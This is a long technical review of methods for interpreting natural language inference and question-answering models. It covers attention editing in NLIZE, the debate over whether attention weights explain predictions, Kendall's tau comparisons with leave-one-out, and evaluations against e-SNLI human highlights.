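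Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, measure the probability that a model is either right on two paraphrases of a problem or wrong on both. If the model gets a share θ of a problem's paraphrases right, that probability is θ² + (1 − θ)². For θ = 0.8 it is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so even a model that gets 80% of the paraphrases right will get one of the two right and the other wrong about a third of the time.

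Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases for 1,000 problems from two variants of NLI. On three of their four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human-written ones. A stability ratio based on automatic translation may therefore make a model look more robust than it would be with human users.

General language models have the same weakness. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them, the newest being GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the majority result across wordings. The models tested are well behind today's, and the questions came without a passage to read.

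### Changing the attention weights

In one of NLIZE's main examples, the premise describes a very young child who "makes a snowball in a large pile of snow". The hypothesis is the same sentence without "very young", so the premise clearly entails it. Replacing "pile" with "heap" in the hypothesis changes the model's label to neutral.

NLIZE's attention display showed that the model had not aligned "pile" with "heap". The user can click on a cell of the attention matrix and set its weight with a slider, and NLIZE then rescales the row so that the weights still add up to one. When an expert aligned the two words by hand, the prediction moved from neutral only as far as the boundary with entailment, so the misalignment explains part of the error. Liu and colleagues suspected that the rest came from the encoder or the word vectors. This fits the model's design, because attention only selects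 what to compare "heap" with.

Another possible explanation is that the edit changed only one of the model's two sets of attention weights. The model uses one set for each direction, and the matrix that Liu and colleagues describe has one row per premise word. In that case, the model was still comparing "heap" with a poor counterpart in the other direction.

A second edit corrected the label. The model had predicted entailment for the premise "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea" and the hypothesis "A woman is drinking green tea", and it had aligned the two "greens". NLIZE overlays each sentence's grammatical structure on the attention display, which made it easy to see that one "green" belongs to "jacket" and the other to "tea". Setting the attention weight between the two "greens" to zero changed the prediction to neutral.

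The basic decomposable model couldn't have learned to make this edit, so the edit doesn't show that the model needs better attention. Parikh and colleagues designed the model to ignore word order, so it can't distinguish the premise from "A woman in a jacket is drinking green tea", which has the same words and does entail the hypothesis. It must give both pairs the same label, so one label will be wrong. The expert's edit used grammatical information that the model did not have, and the same edit on the reordered premise would turn a correct answer into an error.

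Rescaling the row makes the result even harder to interpret. Suppose the premise's "green" originally had a weight of 0.8 on the other "green", 0.1 on "tea" and 0.1 on everything else. After the edit, rescaling raises the weight on "tea" to 0.5, so the model compares "green" mainly with "tea". The new label could come partly from this odd comparison.

The model can also predict the right label despite a strange alignment. For the premise "A couple is taking a break from bicycling" and the hypothesis "sisters sit next to their bikes", it aligned "taking" with "next" and still correctly predicted neutral.

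### Changing the label

NLIZE users can also drag a wrong prediction to the correct label and have the tool adjust the model's parameters to match. Training on that one pair without any restriction could alter the model in unexpected ways. Liu and colleagues therefore borrowed an idea from the margin-infused relaxed algorithm (MIRA), a method for learning from one example at a time while changing the model as little as possible. The tool looks for the parameters W′ that minimize

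C · J(W′) + ‖W′ − W₀‖²

Here W₀ is the original parameters, J is the model's loss on the pair with its new label, and the last term is the sum of the squared parameter changes. The constant C sets how much fixing the label matters relative to keeping the parameters close to W₀. For a model with a single parameter that starts at 0 and a loss of (w − 1)², the best parameter value is C / (1 + C), which is 0.5 for C = 1 and 0.9 for C = 9. A real network has no such formula, so NLIZE uses gradient descent, which finds a small change that may not be the smallest.

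The user can allow or block changes in the encoder, the attention stage and the classifier separately, which gives seven combinations with at least one stage free to change. Liu and colleagues tried all seven on a neutral pair that the model had labelled entailment. All except the update restricted to the attention stage moved the prediction close to the neutral corner.

The experts' tentative interpretation was that attention combines word meanings but doesn't create new ones. The model's equations partly support this. The attention stage can only output weighted averages of the other sentence's vectors. Changing the encoder alters the vectors themselves, and changing the classifier alters how the model uses them to make a prediction. But this was one pair, and a larger C might have let the attention-only update succeed. For the two "greens", changing the attention weights was enough.

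The six successes also don't locate the error. Updating only the encoder worked, and so did updating only the classifier, so a successful repair doesn't show that the updated stage was at fault. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem in a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They searched for the best possible edit to 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, and it made the model about as truthful as retraining it without restricting the changes to those heads. The best edits to 16 random heads were often just as effective. Of 24 randomly chosen single heads, five were enough on their own. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) likewise argues that a successful edit doesn't show that changing that component was necessary or the best option.

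A small change in parameters can still alter many other predictions. Rerunning the 10,000 development pairs after each repair and counting the labels that changed would measure this effect. Liu and colleagues report how far the parameters moved in each stage, which doesn't show how many predictions changed.

### Questions about a passage

For reading comprehension, the library displays BiDAF, the LSTM-based model that copies its answer from the passage. A full passage doesn't fit in a readable matrix, so the display draws each sentence as a colored bar, and the user selects one to see its word-by-word weights. Liu and colleagues rescale the single weight per passage word to a range of 0 to 1 to make differences between words easier to see. This can mislead, because weights between 0.009 and 0.011 then look as varied as weights between 0 and 0.5.

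Liu and colleagues use the example of a "how many" question about a passage that mentions the Falcon 9 rocket. The word "Two", in the sentence containing the answer, aligned well with "many". The "9" in the rocket's name did too, which they flagged as a possible source of errors.

Deleting "partial" from the question changed the model's answer to "No". Liu and colleagues count this answer as correct too, because the deletion changed what the question asked. An unchanged answer could have been worse, since it might have meant that the model was ignoring "partial". "No" was already the second most probable answer to the original question, so the deletion may have shifted the probabilities only slightly.

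The model still answered correctly when "how many" was replaced with "which". It may be robust, or it may have hardly used the words that asked for a number. More edits to the same question, such as asking "when" or "who", would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the answer changes.

In BiDAF, deleting a word also changes the vectors of the words around it. Dür, Filzmoser and Rauber built an interactive tool that shows this effect in an NLI model trained on SNLI. The user removes words and sees how the activations change in every layer. When they removed a noun, activations changed most for words linguistically connected to it, such as a preposition that refers to it. A change in the attention weights after such an edit may therefore be a side effect of changes in the remaining words' vectors.

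### Feedback from users

Liu and colleagues demonstrated NLIZE to four visualization researchers, who mainly criticized the interface, such as how hard it was to find the correct label. After fixing these problems, they gave five doctoral-level NLP students 30 minutes each with the tool. The students typically entered two similar sentences, changed a few words or negated the hypothesis, and then checked the attention and prediction again.

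One student quickly found a pair with a wrong alignment but a correct label. He also found a pair where both were wrong, and correcting the alignment didn't correct the label. Another student wanted to examine several similar examples at once. Students who didn't specialize in NLI found the number of views challenging at first. All five considered the tool convenient for exploring hypotheses. In a similar 30-minute evaluation of the library, also with five doctoral students, some told Liu and colleagues that it might give too little guidance to users who don't know the model well.

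These sessions show that people with the right background can learn to use the tools quickly. They did not test whether the students' hypotheses about the model were correct, or whether the tools led the students to better hypotheses than scripts would have.

### From cases to rates

Editing the attention by hand corrected the label for the two "greens" but not for the student's pair. These examples can't show how often such edits work, because people chose the pairs for being interesting. Later researchers replaced attention weights systematically across whole datasets.

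NLIZE could have been used to estimate how often correcting the alignment fixes a wrong prediction. A model with 86% accuracy makes about 1,400 errors on 10,000 pairs. Someone could draw 100 of these errors at random, correct the alignment in each, and count how many labels become correct. If 30 did, the share among all errors would probably be between 21% and 39%. The hard part would be deciding on the correct alignment for each pair before seeing how the edit changes the prediction.

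Two members of the NLIZE team later tested alignments on a large scale by automating that decision. In *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic*, Li and Srikumar (2019) trained models with a rule that added a fixed bonus to the raw attention score of words related in ConceptNet, a database of relations between words and concepts. For a version of the decomposable model with an LSTM encoder, the rule raised accuracy on SNLI from 61.2% to 64.9% with 1% of the training data. With all the data, accuracy was 86.9% with the rule and 87.1% without it.

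The rule raised BiDAF's score for overlap with the correct answer from 57.5 to 61.5 with 10% of the training data, and from 75.7 to 77.4 with all of it. So encouraging sensible alignments helped most when the model had little data to learn from. These gains don't measure how many of a trained model's errors come from bad alignments, since the other stages could adapt to the rule during training. The rule also only encourages links, so it can't fix a harmful one like the link between the two "greens".

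Current tools make it easier to go from a single case to a larger sample. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer for language models that shows the vector at every word and layer, and lets the user edit any of these vectors and rerun the layers above it. To trace where information came from, the viewer multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, because a word with a high weight can contribute little if its vector is short.

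Zahedi and colleagues used the viewer to find patterns in single prompts to the model Gemma-3-4B-it, and then tested them on many more. In one experiment, the model had to name a country's capital. They replaced the component for that country, in the vector at the country's name, with the component for another country. At the best layer, the model then gave the other country's capital for 73% of pairs, while random edits of the same size never worked. The same kind of edit also looked promising when the model had to name a word's opposite. Changing "undue" to "rural" inside the model changed its answer from "due" to "urban", but the edit failed for the other 99 pairs of words tested.

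## Tests of whether attention weights agree with word removal

If attention weights measured importance, deleting a word with a high weight would usually change a model's output more than deleting a word with a low weight. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this across whole datasets (SNLI, the CNN questions and three bAbI tasks). Ranking words by attention weight and by the effect of deleting each one (leave-one-out) gave only loosely similar orders. The result started a long dispute over whether attention explains anything and whether agreement with leave-one-out is a fair test.

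Jain and Wallace tested a simpler architecture instead of the decomposable attention model or BiDAF. A bidirectional LSTM turns each word of the premise or passage into a vector. The model sets each word's attention weight by comparing its vector with a single vector for the whole hypothesis or question, then passes the weighted average of the word vectors to the classifier. Therefore only the words of the premise or passage have attention weights, and each has one.

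Each leave-one-out score was the total variation distance between the model's output probabilities with and without the word, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities. If deleting a word changes the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the distance is 0.4. The distance doesn't show whether a word supports the prediction or counts against it, which suits the comparison because attention weights have no sign either.

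### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives invented scores for the premise "A woman closes her eyes" and the hypothesis "The woman has her eyes open", using two models that have the same attention weights but react differently when words are deleted.

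| Word | Attention weight | Leave-one-out, model A | Leave-one-out, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| eyes | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| closes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| woman | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| her | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Five words form ten pairs. For both models, attention and leave-one-out put seven pairs in the same order and three in opposite orders, so τ = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. But an attention heat map would be much more misleading for model B, where removing the word with the highest weight has almost no effect. In model A, the two words with the highest weights are also the two that matter most, and two of the three disagreements involve words that hardly matter.

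Jain and Wallace report these average values of tau. The bAbI tasks require one, two or three supporting sentences, and the ranges for SNLI cover the three labels.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 14 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
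| bAbI, one sentence | 8 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two sentences | 67 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three sentences | 421 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.44 means that the two measures order 72% of word pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.16 means 58%. Unrelated rankings would agree on about 50%, so the agreement is real but weak. Even on CNN, the correlation was statistically significant for 95% of the articles, because long articles make weak correlations easy to detect.

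Two of the low values may be misleading. A 761-word article has about 289,000 word pairs, and in most of them neither word has much to do with the question, so the 0.16 for CNN largely reflects how the two measures rank irrelevant words. The 0.11 comes from a model that answered only 48% of the two-sentence bAbI questions correctly. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) reports 95.8% on that task with a similar model, so the 0.11 may reflect poor training more than a property of attention.

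### Noise from unimportant words

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words could lower tau, but doubted that this explained their results. They argued that irrelevant words should then also lower the agreement between leave-one-out and gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a word's input to the model changes slightly. Yet on average, tau between gradients and leave-one-out was more than 0.2 higher than tau between attention and leave-one-out.

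SNLI was the only dataset where leave-one-out did not agree considerably better with gradients than with attention, so this argument doesn't rule out noise as the explanation for the NLI result.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, also considered tau misleading because of the low-ranked words. They used the Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the scores, so the few words with large scores influence it more. In the five-word example, it is 0.76 for model A and 0.29 for model B. For their own LSTM, the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.58 on both SNLI and CNN, and 0.56, 0.16 and 0.39 on the three bAbI tasks.

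The CNN figure is far above Jain and Wallace's tau of 0.20, although the models also differ. Switching to integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, lowered the correlation sharply, to 0.38 on SNLI and about zero on the three-sentence bAbI task.

### How the encoder weakens the link

Jain and Wallace also replace the LSTM with a simple averaging encoder, which computes each word's vector independently of the other words. Its attention weights agree much better with gradients than the LSTM's do. They also agree better with leave-one-out, by about 0.375 on average across all the datasets.

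The arithmetic of weighted averages shows why. Write c for the weighted average that goes to the classifier, hᵢ for the vector of word *i* and wᵢ for its weight. If deleting the word leaves the other vectors unchanged and the remaining weights grow in proportion, the average changes by

c(new) − c = [wᵢ / (1 − wᵢ)] · (c − hᵢ)

The effect of removing a word depends on its attention weight and on how much its vector differs from the weighted average. If two words' vectors differ equally from the average, removing a word with a weight of 0.5 shifts the average nine times as far as removing one with a weight of 0.1. With an LSTM, removing a word also changes the other words' vectors, so these two quantities no longer determine the whole effect.

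Mohankumar and colleagues found another problem with the second factor, c − hᵢ. An LSTM's vectors for the words of one text tend to point in similar directions, so this factor is small even for a word with a high weight. They measured this by the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean vector, which was 0.56 for SNLI and 0.45 for CNN, compared with 0.27 and 0.04 for random vectors.

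They then trained an LSTM with a penalty for such similarity. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.56 to 0.91 on the simplest bAbI task and from 0.58 to 0.75 on CNN. Accuracy on CNN fell from 63% to 58%. On SNLI, however, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51, even though the vectors had become much more varied. Similar vectors can therefore explain much of the disagreement in reading comprehension, but apparently not in NLI.

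Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention weights while keeping the word vectors fixed. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one and reran only the classifier, which is the case the formula describes. Their tasks were sorting questions by topic and predicting review ratings, so the results don't directly cover NLI or reading comprehension.

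In 84 to 90% of the texts, neither removing the highest attention weight nor removing a random one changed the predicted class. A second test ranked the weights by attention or by gradient, then removed them in descending order until the prediction changed. For every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

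Mohankumar and colleagues ran the same test on question answering, where removing only a few of the highest weights changed the answer. The model usually attended to the answer words and could not give the right answer without them. This shows that the weights locate the answer, which is useful, but not to a user who already knows the answer and is looking for the supporting evidence.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

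Jain and Wallace also shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, without changing the text or the word vectors, and recorded the median change in output. This median change was small for many texts in which one word originally had a very high weight.

They then searched for "adversarial" weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the output nearly the same. For question answering, they allowed the output to change by a total variation distance of up to 0.05. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. The divergence often came close to this maximum. They argued that if two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can show why the model made it.

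One of their examples is the bAbI passage "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", with the question "Where is Sandra?" Adversarial weights changed the output by only 0.003. But Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, point out that in the question-answering examples, the new weights favored another occurrence of the same word, in this case the other "garden". Both words name the same place, so the answer was bound to stay the same. The difference still matters to someone who wants to know where the model found the answer, because one "garden" is in the sentence about Sandra and the other is in the sentence about John.

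Wiegreffe and Pinter had two broader objections. First, a model learns its attention together with its other parts, so a separate search for weights on a single text may yield weights that no trained model would produce. Second, an explanation need not be unique, so other weights might lead to the same prediction without making the original ones wrong. The second objection is weaker if the explanation is meant to be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention alone doesn't reveal how a model uses its input if the model can produce several very different sets of weights for one prediction.

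To address the first objection, they trained whole models to copy the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, though the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. On film reviews, the new model was as accurate as the original, with an average divergence of 0.41. They then used the weights from such models in a simple model that processes each word separately. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.91 on film reviews with the original attention weights, 0.86 with equal weights and 0.70 with adversarial ones. The original weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task, but this doesn't show which words produced a particular prediction.

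All of these tests used binary text classification. Wiegreffe and Pinter left NLI and question answering to future work, and noted that shuffling the weights had changed the output considerably on the CNN questions. They found Jain and Wallace's low values of tau convincing, and responded only to the shuffling and the adversarial search.

### Does attention matter more with two texts?

On some of Wiegreffe and Pinter's datasets, a model with equal weights did almost as well as one with learned attention. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Vashishth and colleagues argued that this is the normal situation for tasks with one text, whereas tasks with two texts do need attention. They compared learned weights with equal weights, used both in training and in testing, and with learned weights that they shuffled only in testing. These are the accuracies for their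 simpler model:

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 75.7% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| MNLI | 61.1% | 34.5% | 33.5% |
| CNN | 63.4% | 32.6% | 8.6% |
| bAbI, one sentence | 96.1% | 51.7% | 28.3% |
| bAbI, two sentences | 95.8% | 48.4% | 27.5% |
| bAbI, three sentences | 92.8% | 44.4% | 26.1% |

Using equal attention weights in training and testing lowered performance by only about half a percentage point on average for film reviews and other single texts. Vashishth and colleagues concluded that attention reflects a model's reasoning on tasks that involve two texts.

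The NLI results don't support that conclusion, because guessing among three labels also gives about 33%. In the model's equations, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the premise vectors, and the hypothesis affects only the weights. Setting all the weights equal therefore removes all information about the hypothesis, so the model can't determine whether the premise entails it. Equal weights also remove all information about the question in CNN and bAbI, although the model can still guess an answer from the passage.

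This experiment shows that the weights as a whole are essential to this design, but not that the word with the highest weight is the most important. BiDAF, which also uses the question in other ways, lost far less accuracy than these models when Seo and colleagues made its weights over question words equal.

### Measuring the effect of an alignment

Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, had already found that attention in an NLI model can look almost the same whatever the model predicts. They studied ESIM, which reads both sentences with an LSTM, aligns their words through attention and then runs another LSTM over the result. They paired the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses:

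- "A kid is taking a nap in the garden" (contradiction)
- "A kid is having fun in the garden with her family" (neutral)
- "A kid is having fun in the garden" (entailment)

The model got all three right, but the attention maps were similar. Ghaeini and colleagues therefore calculated how sensitive the prediction was to each alignment. For premise word *i* and hypothesis word *j*, with raw attention score e(i, j), the measure is

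saliency(i, j) = |∂S / ∂e(i, j)|

where S is the model's score for its predicted label. This gave a different map for each pair. The alignment of "is playing" with "taking a nap" stood out for the contradiction, and that of "kid" with "her family" stood out for the neutral pair.

The measure also distinguished two versions of ESIM whose attention maps looked alike. Given the hypothesis "A man ordered a book", the larger version correctly predicted entailment when the premise was about John and contradiction when it was about Mary, while the smaller version predicted neutral for both. Only the larger version's predictions were sensitive to the alignment of "John" or "Mary" with "man".

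These are a few chosen examples, and Ghaeini and colleagues did not test whether saliency predicts the effect of deleting words. Saliency can also miss important alignments. The derivative of a softmax weight *w* with respect to its own raw score is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only 0.04 for a weight of 0.96. If the model aligns two words very strongly, a slight change in their raw score therefore has little effect, even if removing the alignment would change the prediction. Researchers later applied gradients of attention to question answering.

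### Transformers

Most of the dispute was about LSTMs and other encoder models that classify text (*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, 2026). In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) extended the correlation test to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They scored each word with attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each input word reaches the final layer. They compared these scores with those from five other methods, including LIME and two fast approximations of SHAP.

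Attention rollout agreed weakly with LIME, with a tau of 0.14 on SNLI and 0.27 on MNLI, but other methods also agreed weakly with each other. Tau between LIME and integrated gradients was 0.15 on SNLI and 0.18 on MNLI. Between the two versions of SHAP, which are meant to approximate the same quantity, it was 0.09 and 0.18. Almost every method therefore fails if it is judged by its agreement with the others.

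Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods. They added that when two words together create a contradiction, it isn't clear which should rank higher. With a pair like "closes" and "open", any method that has to rank one above the other makes a distinction that the model may not make.

### Which measure is wrong

A low tau means that a user can't substitute attention weights for leave-one-out scores, but it doesn't establish which of the two describes the model less accurately. Jain and Wallace said they did not regard leave-one-out or gradients as the ground truth.

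In the repeating contract, leave-one-out gives both statements of the notice period a score of zero. If a model gave each statement an attention weight of 0.5, its attention would indicate where the answer came from better than leave-one-out does, but the comparison would count the difference as disagreement. News articles often repeat names, so this weakness of leave-one-out could explain some of the disagreement on CNN. How much is unknown, because measuring it would require deleting several mentions at once.

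A better approach tests each explanation directly instead of comparing it with another. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this with seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the important words. They kept the 20% of words with the highest attention scores, deleted the rest and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of words of the same size. The words chosen by attention preserved more of the prediction than the random sets 64 to 86% of the time, depending on the model, so attention was informative for all seven.

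However, the result for one model depended on how Basu and Chakraborty removed the other words. When they replaced those words with words from other examples, attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 fell from 86% to 43%, which is worse than chance, while for Qwen 2.5 it stayed at about 77%. Gradients did well for Llama 3.2 under both procedures, at 84% and 83%. Whether attention is a good explanation therefore varies even among transformers doing the same task.

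Recent methods no longer treat the raw weights as the explanation. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, consider a plain average over a language model's attention heads unreliable. Their method, AT2, instead learns how much each head should count:

score(j) = Σₕ cₕ · aₕ(j)

Here aₕ(j) is the weight that head *h* gives to word *j*, and cₕ is a coefficient fitted to the measured effects of removing parts of the input. Once the coefficients are fitted, AT2 performs about as well as methods that need many removals for each text, with much less computation. The weights of individual heads therefore contain information about the effect of removing a word, but interpreting them requires first measuring the effects of actual removals.

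The choice of removals still matters. AT2 learns from random combinations of deletions, some of which would remove both notice statements from the contract. *Jevidence* (2026) trains a related method on leave-one-out scores. If its training contracts repeated the notice period, the correct score for each statement would be zero, and the method would learn to ignore the sentences that contain the answer.

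## Comparisons with words that people marked as important

Researchers have also tested the plausibility of explanations by asking people which words justify the correct label and checking how many of those words each explanation picks out. On NLI, LIME has matched people's choices better than raw attention weights have, but simple gradients have sometimes done better than LIME, and a few published scores are no higher than the score from marking every word.

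### The e-SNLI highlights

Most of these comparisons use the annotations from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). Crowdworkers saw a sentence pair from SNLI with its correct label. They highlighted the words they considered essential for the label, then explained the label in a sentence that had to include at least half of those words. One worker explained that the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" because holding a stick implies using one's hands.

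The rules for highlighting depended on the label:

- For entailment, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis.

Camburu and colleagues also asked workers to concentrate on the less obvious words and to ignore parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats. These rules helped produce good written explanations, but they cause problems when the highlights are used to evaluate models. A pair is neutral because the premise leaves something open, so a model has to use the premise to recognize that the pair is neutral. Yet any premise word in an explanation of a neutral pair counts as an error.

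People also differ in what they highlight. Each training pair in e-SNLI has one set of highlights, and each validation and test pair has three. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets with annotations of this kind. It compares each e-SNLI annotator's highlights with the majority of the three and reports an average F1 of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two people probably agree less than that, since each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.

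### Precision, recall and marking everything

Precision is the share of an explanation's words that people also marked. Recall is the share of people's words that the explanation includes. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If people marked only "closes" in the premise "A woman closes her eyes", an explanation that marks "closes" and "eyes" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

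An explanation that marks every word has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share of words that people marked. If that share is *b*, the F1 is 2b / (1 + b). Any useful explanation should beat this score, which can be high. If people marked half of all words, it would be 0.67.

### Four explanations of one LSTM

Thorne and colleagues compared attention, LIME and Anchors on a single LSTM model with an accuracy of about 81% on SNLI. For attention, they selected every word whose weight exceeded a threshold. They counted a word as marked by people if any annotator had marked it. Annotators marked 18.5% of premise words and 35.2% of hypothesis words, so a method that selected every word would get an F1 of 31.2 for the premise and 52.1 for the hypothesis, on a scale of 0 to 100.

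| Explanation | Premise precision | Premise F1 | Hypothesis precision | Hypothesis F1 | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every word | 18.5 | 31.2 | 35.2 | 52.1 | – |
| Attention | 20.0 | 19.6 | 46.7 | 39.9 | 0.01 |
| Attention with three regularizers | 19.2 | 22.2 | 53.4 | 57.8 | – |
| LIME | 60.6 | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.6 | 64 |
| Anchors | 42.1 | 27.1 | 53.1 | 58.0 | 10 |
| Tagger trained on the highlights | 86.9 | 55.7 | 81.2 | 65.4 | 0.02 |

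In both the premise and the hypothesis, plain attention had a lower F1 than marking every word would, and Anchors did too in the premise. But an explanation can get a low F1 by marking too few words as well as by marking the wrong ones. Anchors' precision and recall imply that it marked only about 9% of premise words. People had also marked more than 40% of those, compared with less than 20% of words chosen at random. Attention's choices were barely better than random in the premise but clearly better in the hypothesis, so its weights there contained some information despite the low F1.

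LIME's premise score is the most informative number in the table because LIME used only the model's outputs and had no access to the highlights. If three in five of the premise words it selected are words that people chose, then the model's output must depend on many of the words that people consider important. The tagger's premise score was slightly higher, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to it because it was trained to predict the highlights directly. Thorne and colleagues noticed that it tended to mark words that often appear in highlights, such as "man", "woman" and "dog", whether or not they had much to do with the label.

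The design of this model may partly explain attention's poor result. In Thorne and colleagues' formula, the classifier receives only the last vector of each sentence, multiplied by that position's weight. If the code matches the formula, the weights of all other words influence the label only because the weights must add up to one. There would then be little reason to expect important words to have high weights.

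### Pushing attention towards fewer words

The three regularizers in the table are extra terms in the training loss. Thorne and colleagues took the idea from multiple-instance learning, in which a model sees labels only for whole groups of items (here, sentence pairs) but has to work out labels for the items themselves (here, words). With *a* standing for the attention weights of one sentence, the terms are:

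- R₁ = −Σ a log a, the entropy, which is highest when all words have equal weight. For ten words it is 2.3 with equal weights and 0 with all the weight on one word.
- R₂ = (max a − 1)², which pushes at least one weight towards 1. For the premise of a neutral pair the term is (max a)² instead, which pushes all weights down.
- R₃ = (min a)², which pushes at least one weight towards 0.

With R₁ alone, F1 on the hypothesis rose from 39.9 to 46.0. With R₂ and R₃ it rose to 51.0, and with all three terms to 57.8, about the same as Anchors. Both precision and recall improved. On the premise, the three terms raised F1 by less than three points, and precision fell slightly, so the gain came only from marking more words.

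The highlights influenced the result even though they are not part of the loss. Thorne and colleagues used them to choose among models, by F1 on the development set's hypotheses, and the exception for neutral premises copies the rule that the annotators followed. Unlike LIME's score, the score of 57.8 is therefore not independent evidence that the model uses the words people marked.

### Does LIME keep its lead?

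DeYoung and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model that runs an LSTM with attention on top of BERT. To avoid choosing a threshold, they measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds. On e-SNLI, LIME scored 0.513, gradients 0.416, attention 0.395 and random scores 0.357. LIME therefore still does better than attention on a much more accurate model, although attention is now a little better than chance.

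LIME's lead over gradients is less secure. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, also tested BERT on e-SNLI and got about 0.65 for gradients and 0.40 for LIME, using mean average precision, a similar measure. One reason for such reversals is that gradient scores can be calculated in several ways. A word's gradient has one number for each dimension of its vector, and these must be combined into a single score. Averaging them lets positive and negative numbers cancel out, unless absolute values or squares are taken first. Zaman and Belinkov found that choices of this kind matter a lot for some methods, and that the methods that best matched the words people marked were not the most faithful ones.

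In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) looked only at entailment pairs. Their model encodes each sentence with an LSTM and compares every word with a summary vector of the other sentence. Most of the attention fell on words such as "the" and on punctuation.

A simple heuristic did better, with a correlation of 0.52 between its scores and people's highlights. It scores a word by adding up the similarities between that word's vector and the vectors of the content words in the other sentence. But it doesn't use the model's prediction and would highlight the same words for a model that guessed at random, so its agreement with people isn't evidence about any model.

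### SE-NLI: learning to predict deletions

LIME is slow because it runs the model thousands of times for each sentence pair. *Explaining Text Matching on Neural Natural Language Inference* (Kim, Jang and Allan, 2020) presents a faster system, SE-NLI. During training, SE-NLI learns from many deletions which words matter, so it can score the words of a new pair in a single run.

It gives each word three scores instead of one. "Match" is for words whose meaning the two sentences share, "conflict" for words that create a contradiction, and "mismatch" for hypothesis words that the premise doesn't support. Training on one pair works as follows:

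1. Join the premise and hypothesis, pick a random starting word and delete a run of words from there. Half of the runs are one word long, a quarter are two words long, and so on. Do this 20 times.
2. Run the classifier on each shortened text and record how far the probability of entailment (for match), contradiction (for conflict) and neutral (for mismatch) has fallen.
3. Subtract 0.1 for every deleted word beyond the third, because long deletions change the output for uninteresting reasons.
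4. For each of the three scores, keep the deletion with the largest remaining fall. If it is below 0.3, skip that score for this pair.
5. Train the model to predict which words that deletion removed.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to contradiction between "A woman closes her eyes" and "The woman has her eyes open". If deleting "open" lowers the probability to 0.1, that deletion scores 0.8. Deleting "has her eyes open" might lower the probability just as far, but it scores only 0.7 because it removes four words. The training label for conflict is therefore "open" alone.

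The explanations come from the same BERT network that predicts the label, with a small extra output layer for each of the three scores. Kim and colleagues alternated between training on labels and training on deletions. Training this way took 33 hours instead of 21 and barely changed accuracy on MNLI (84.5% against 84.4%).

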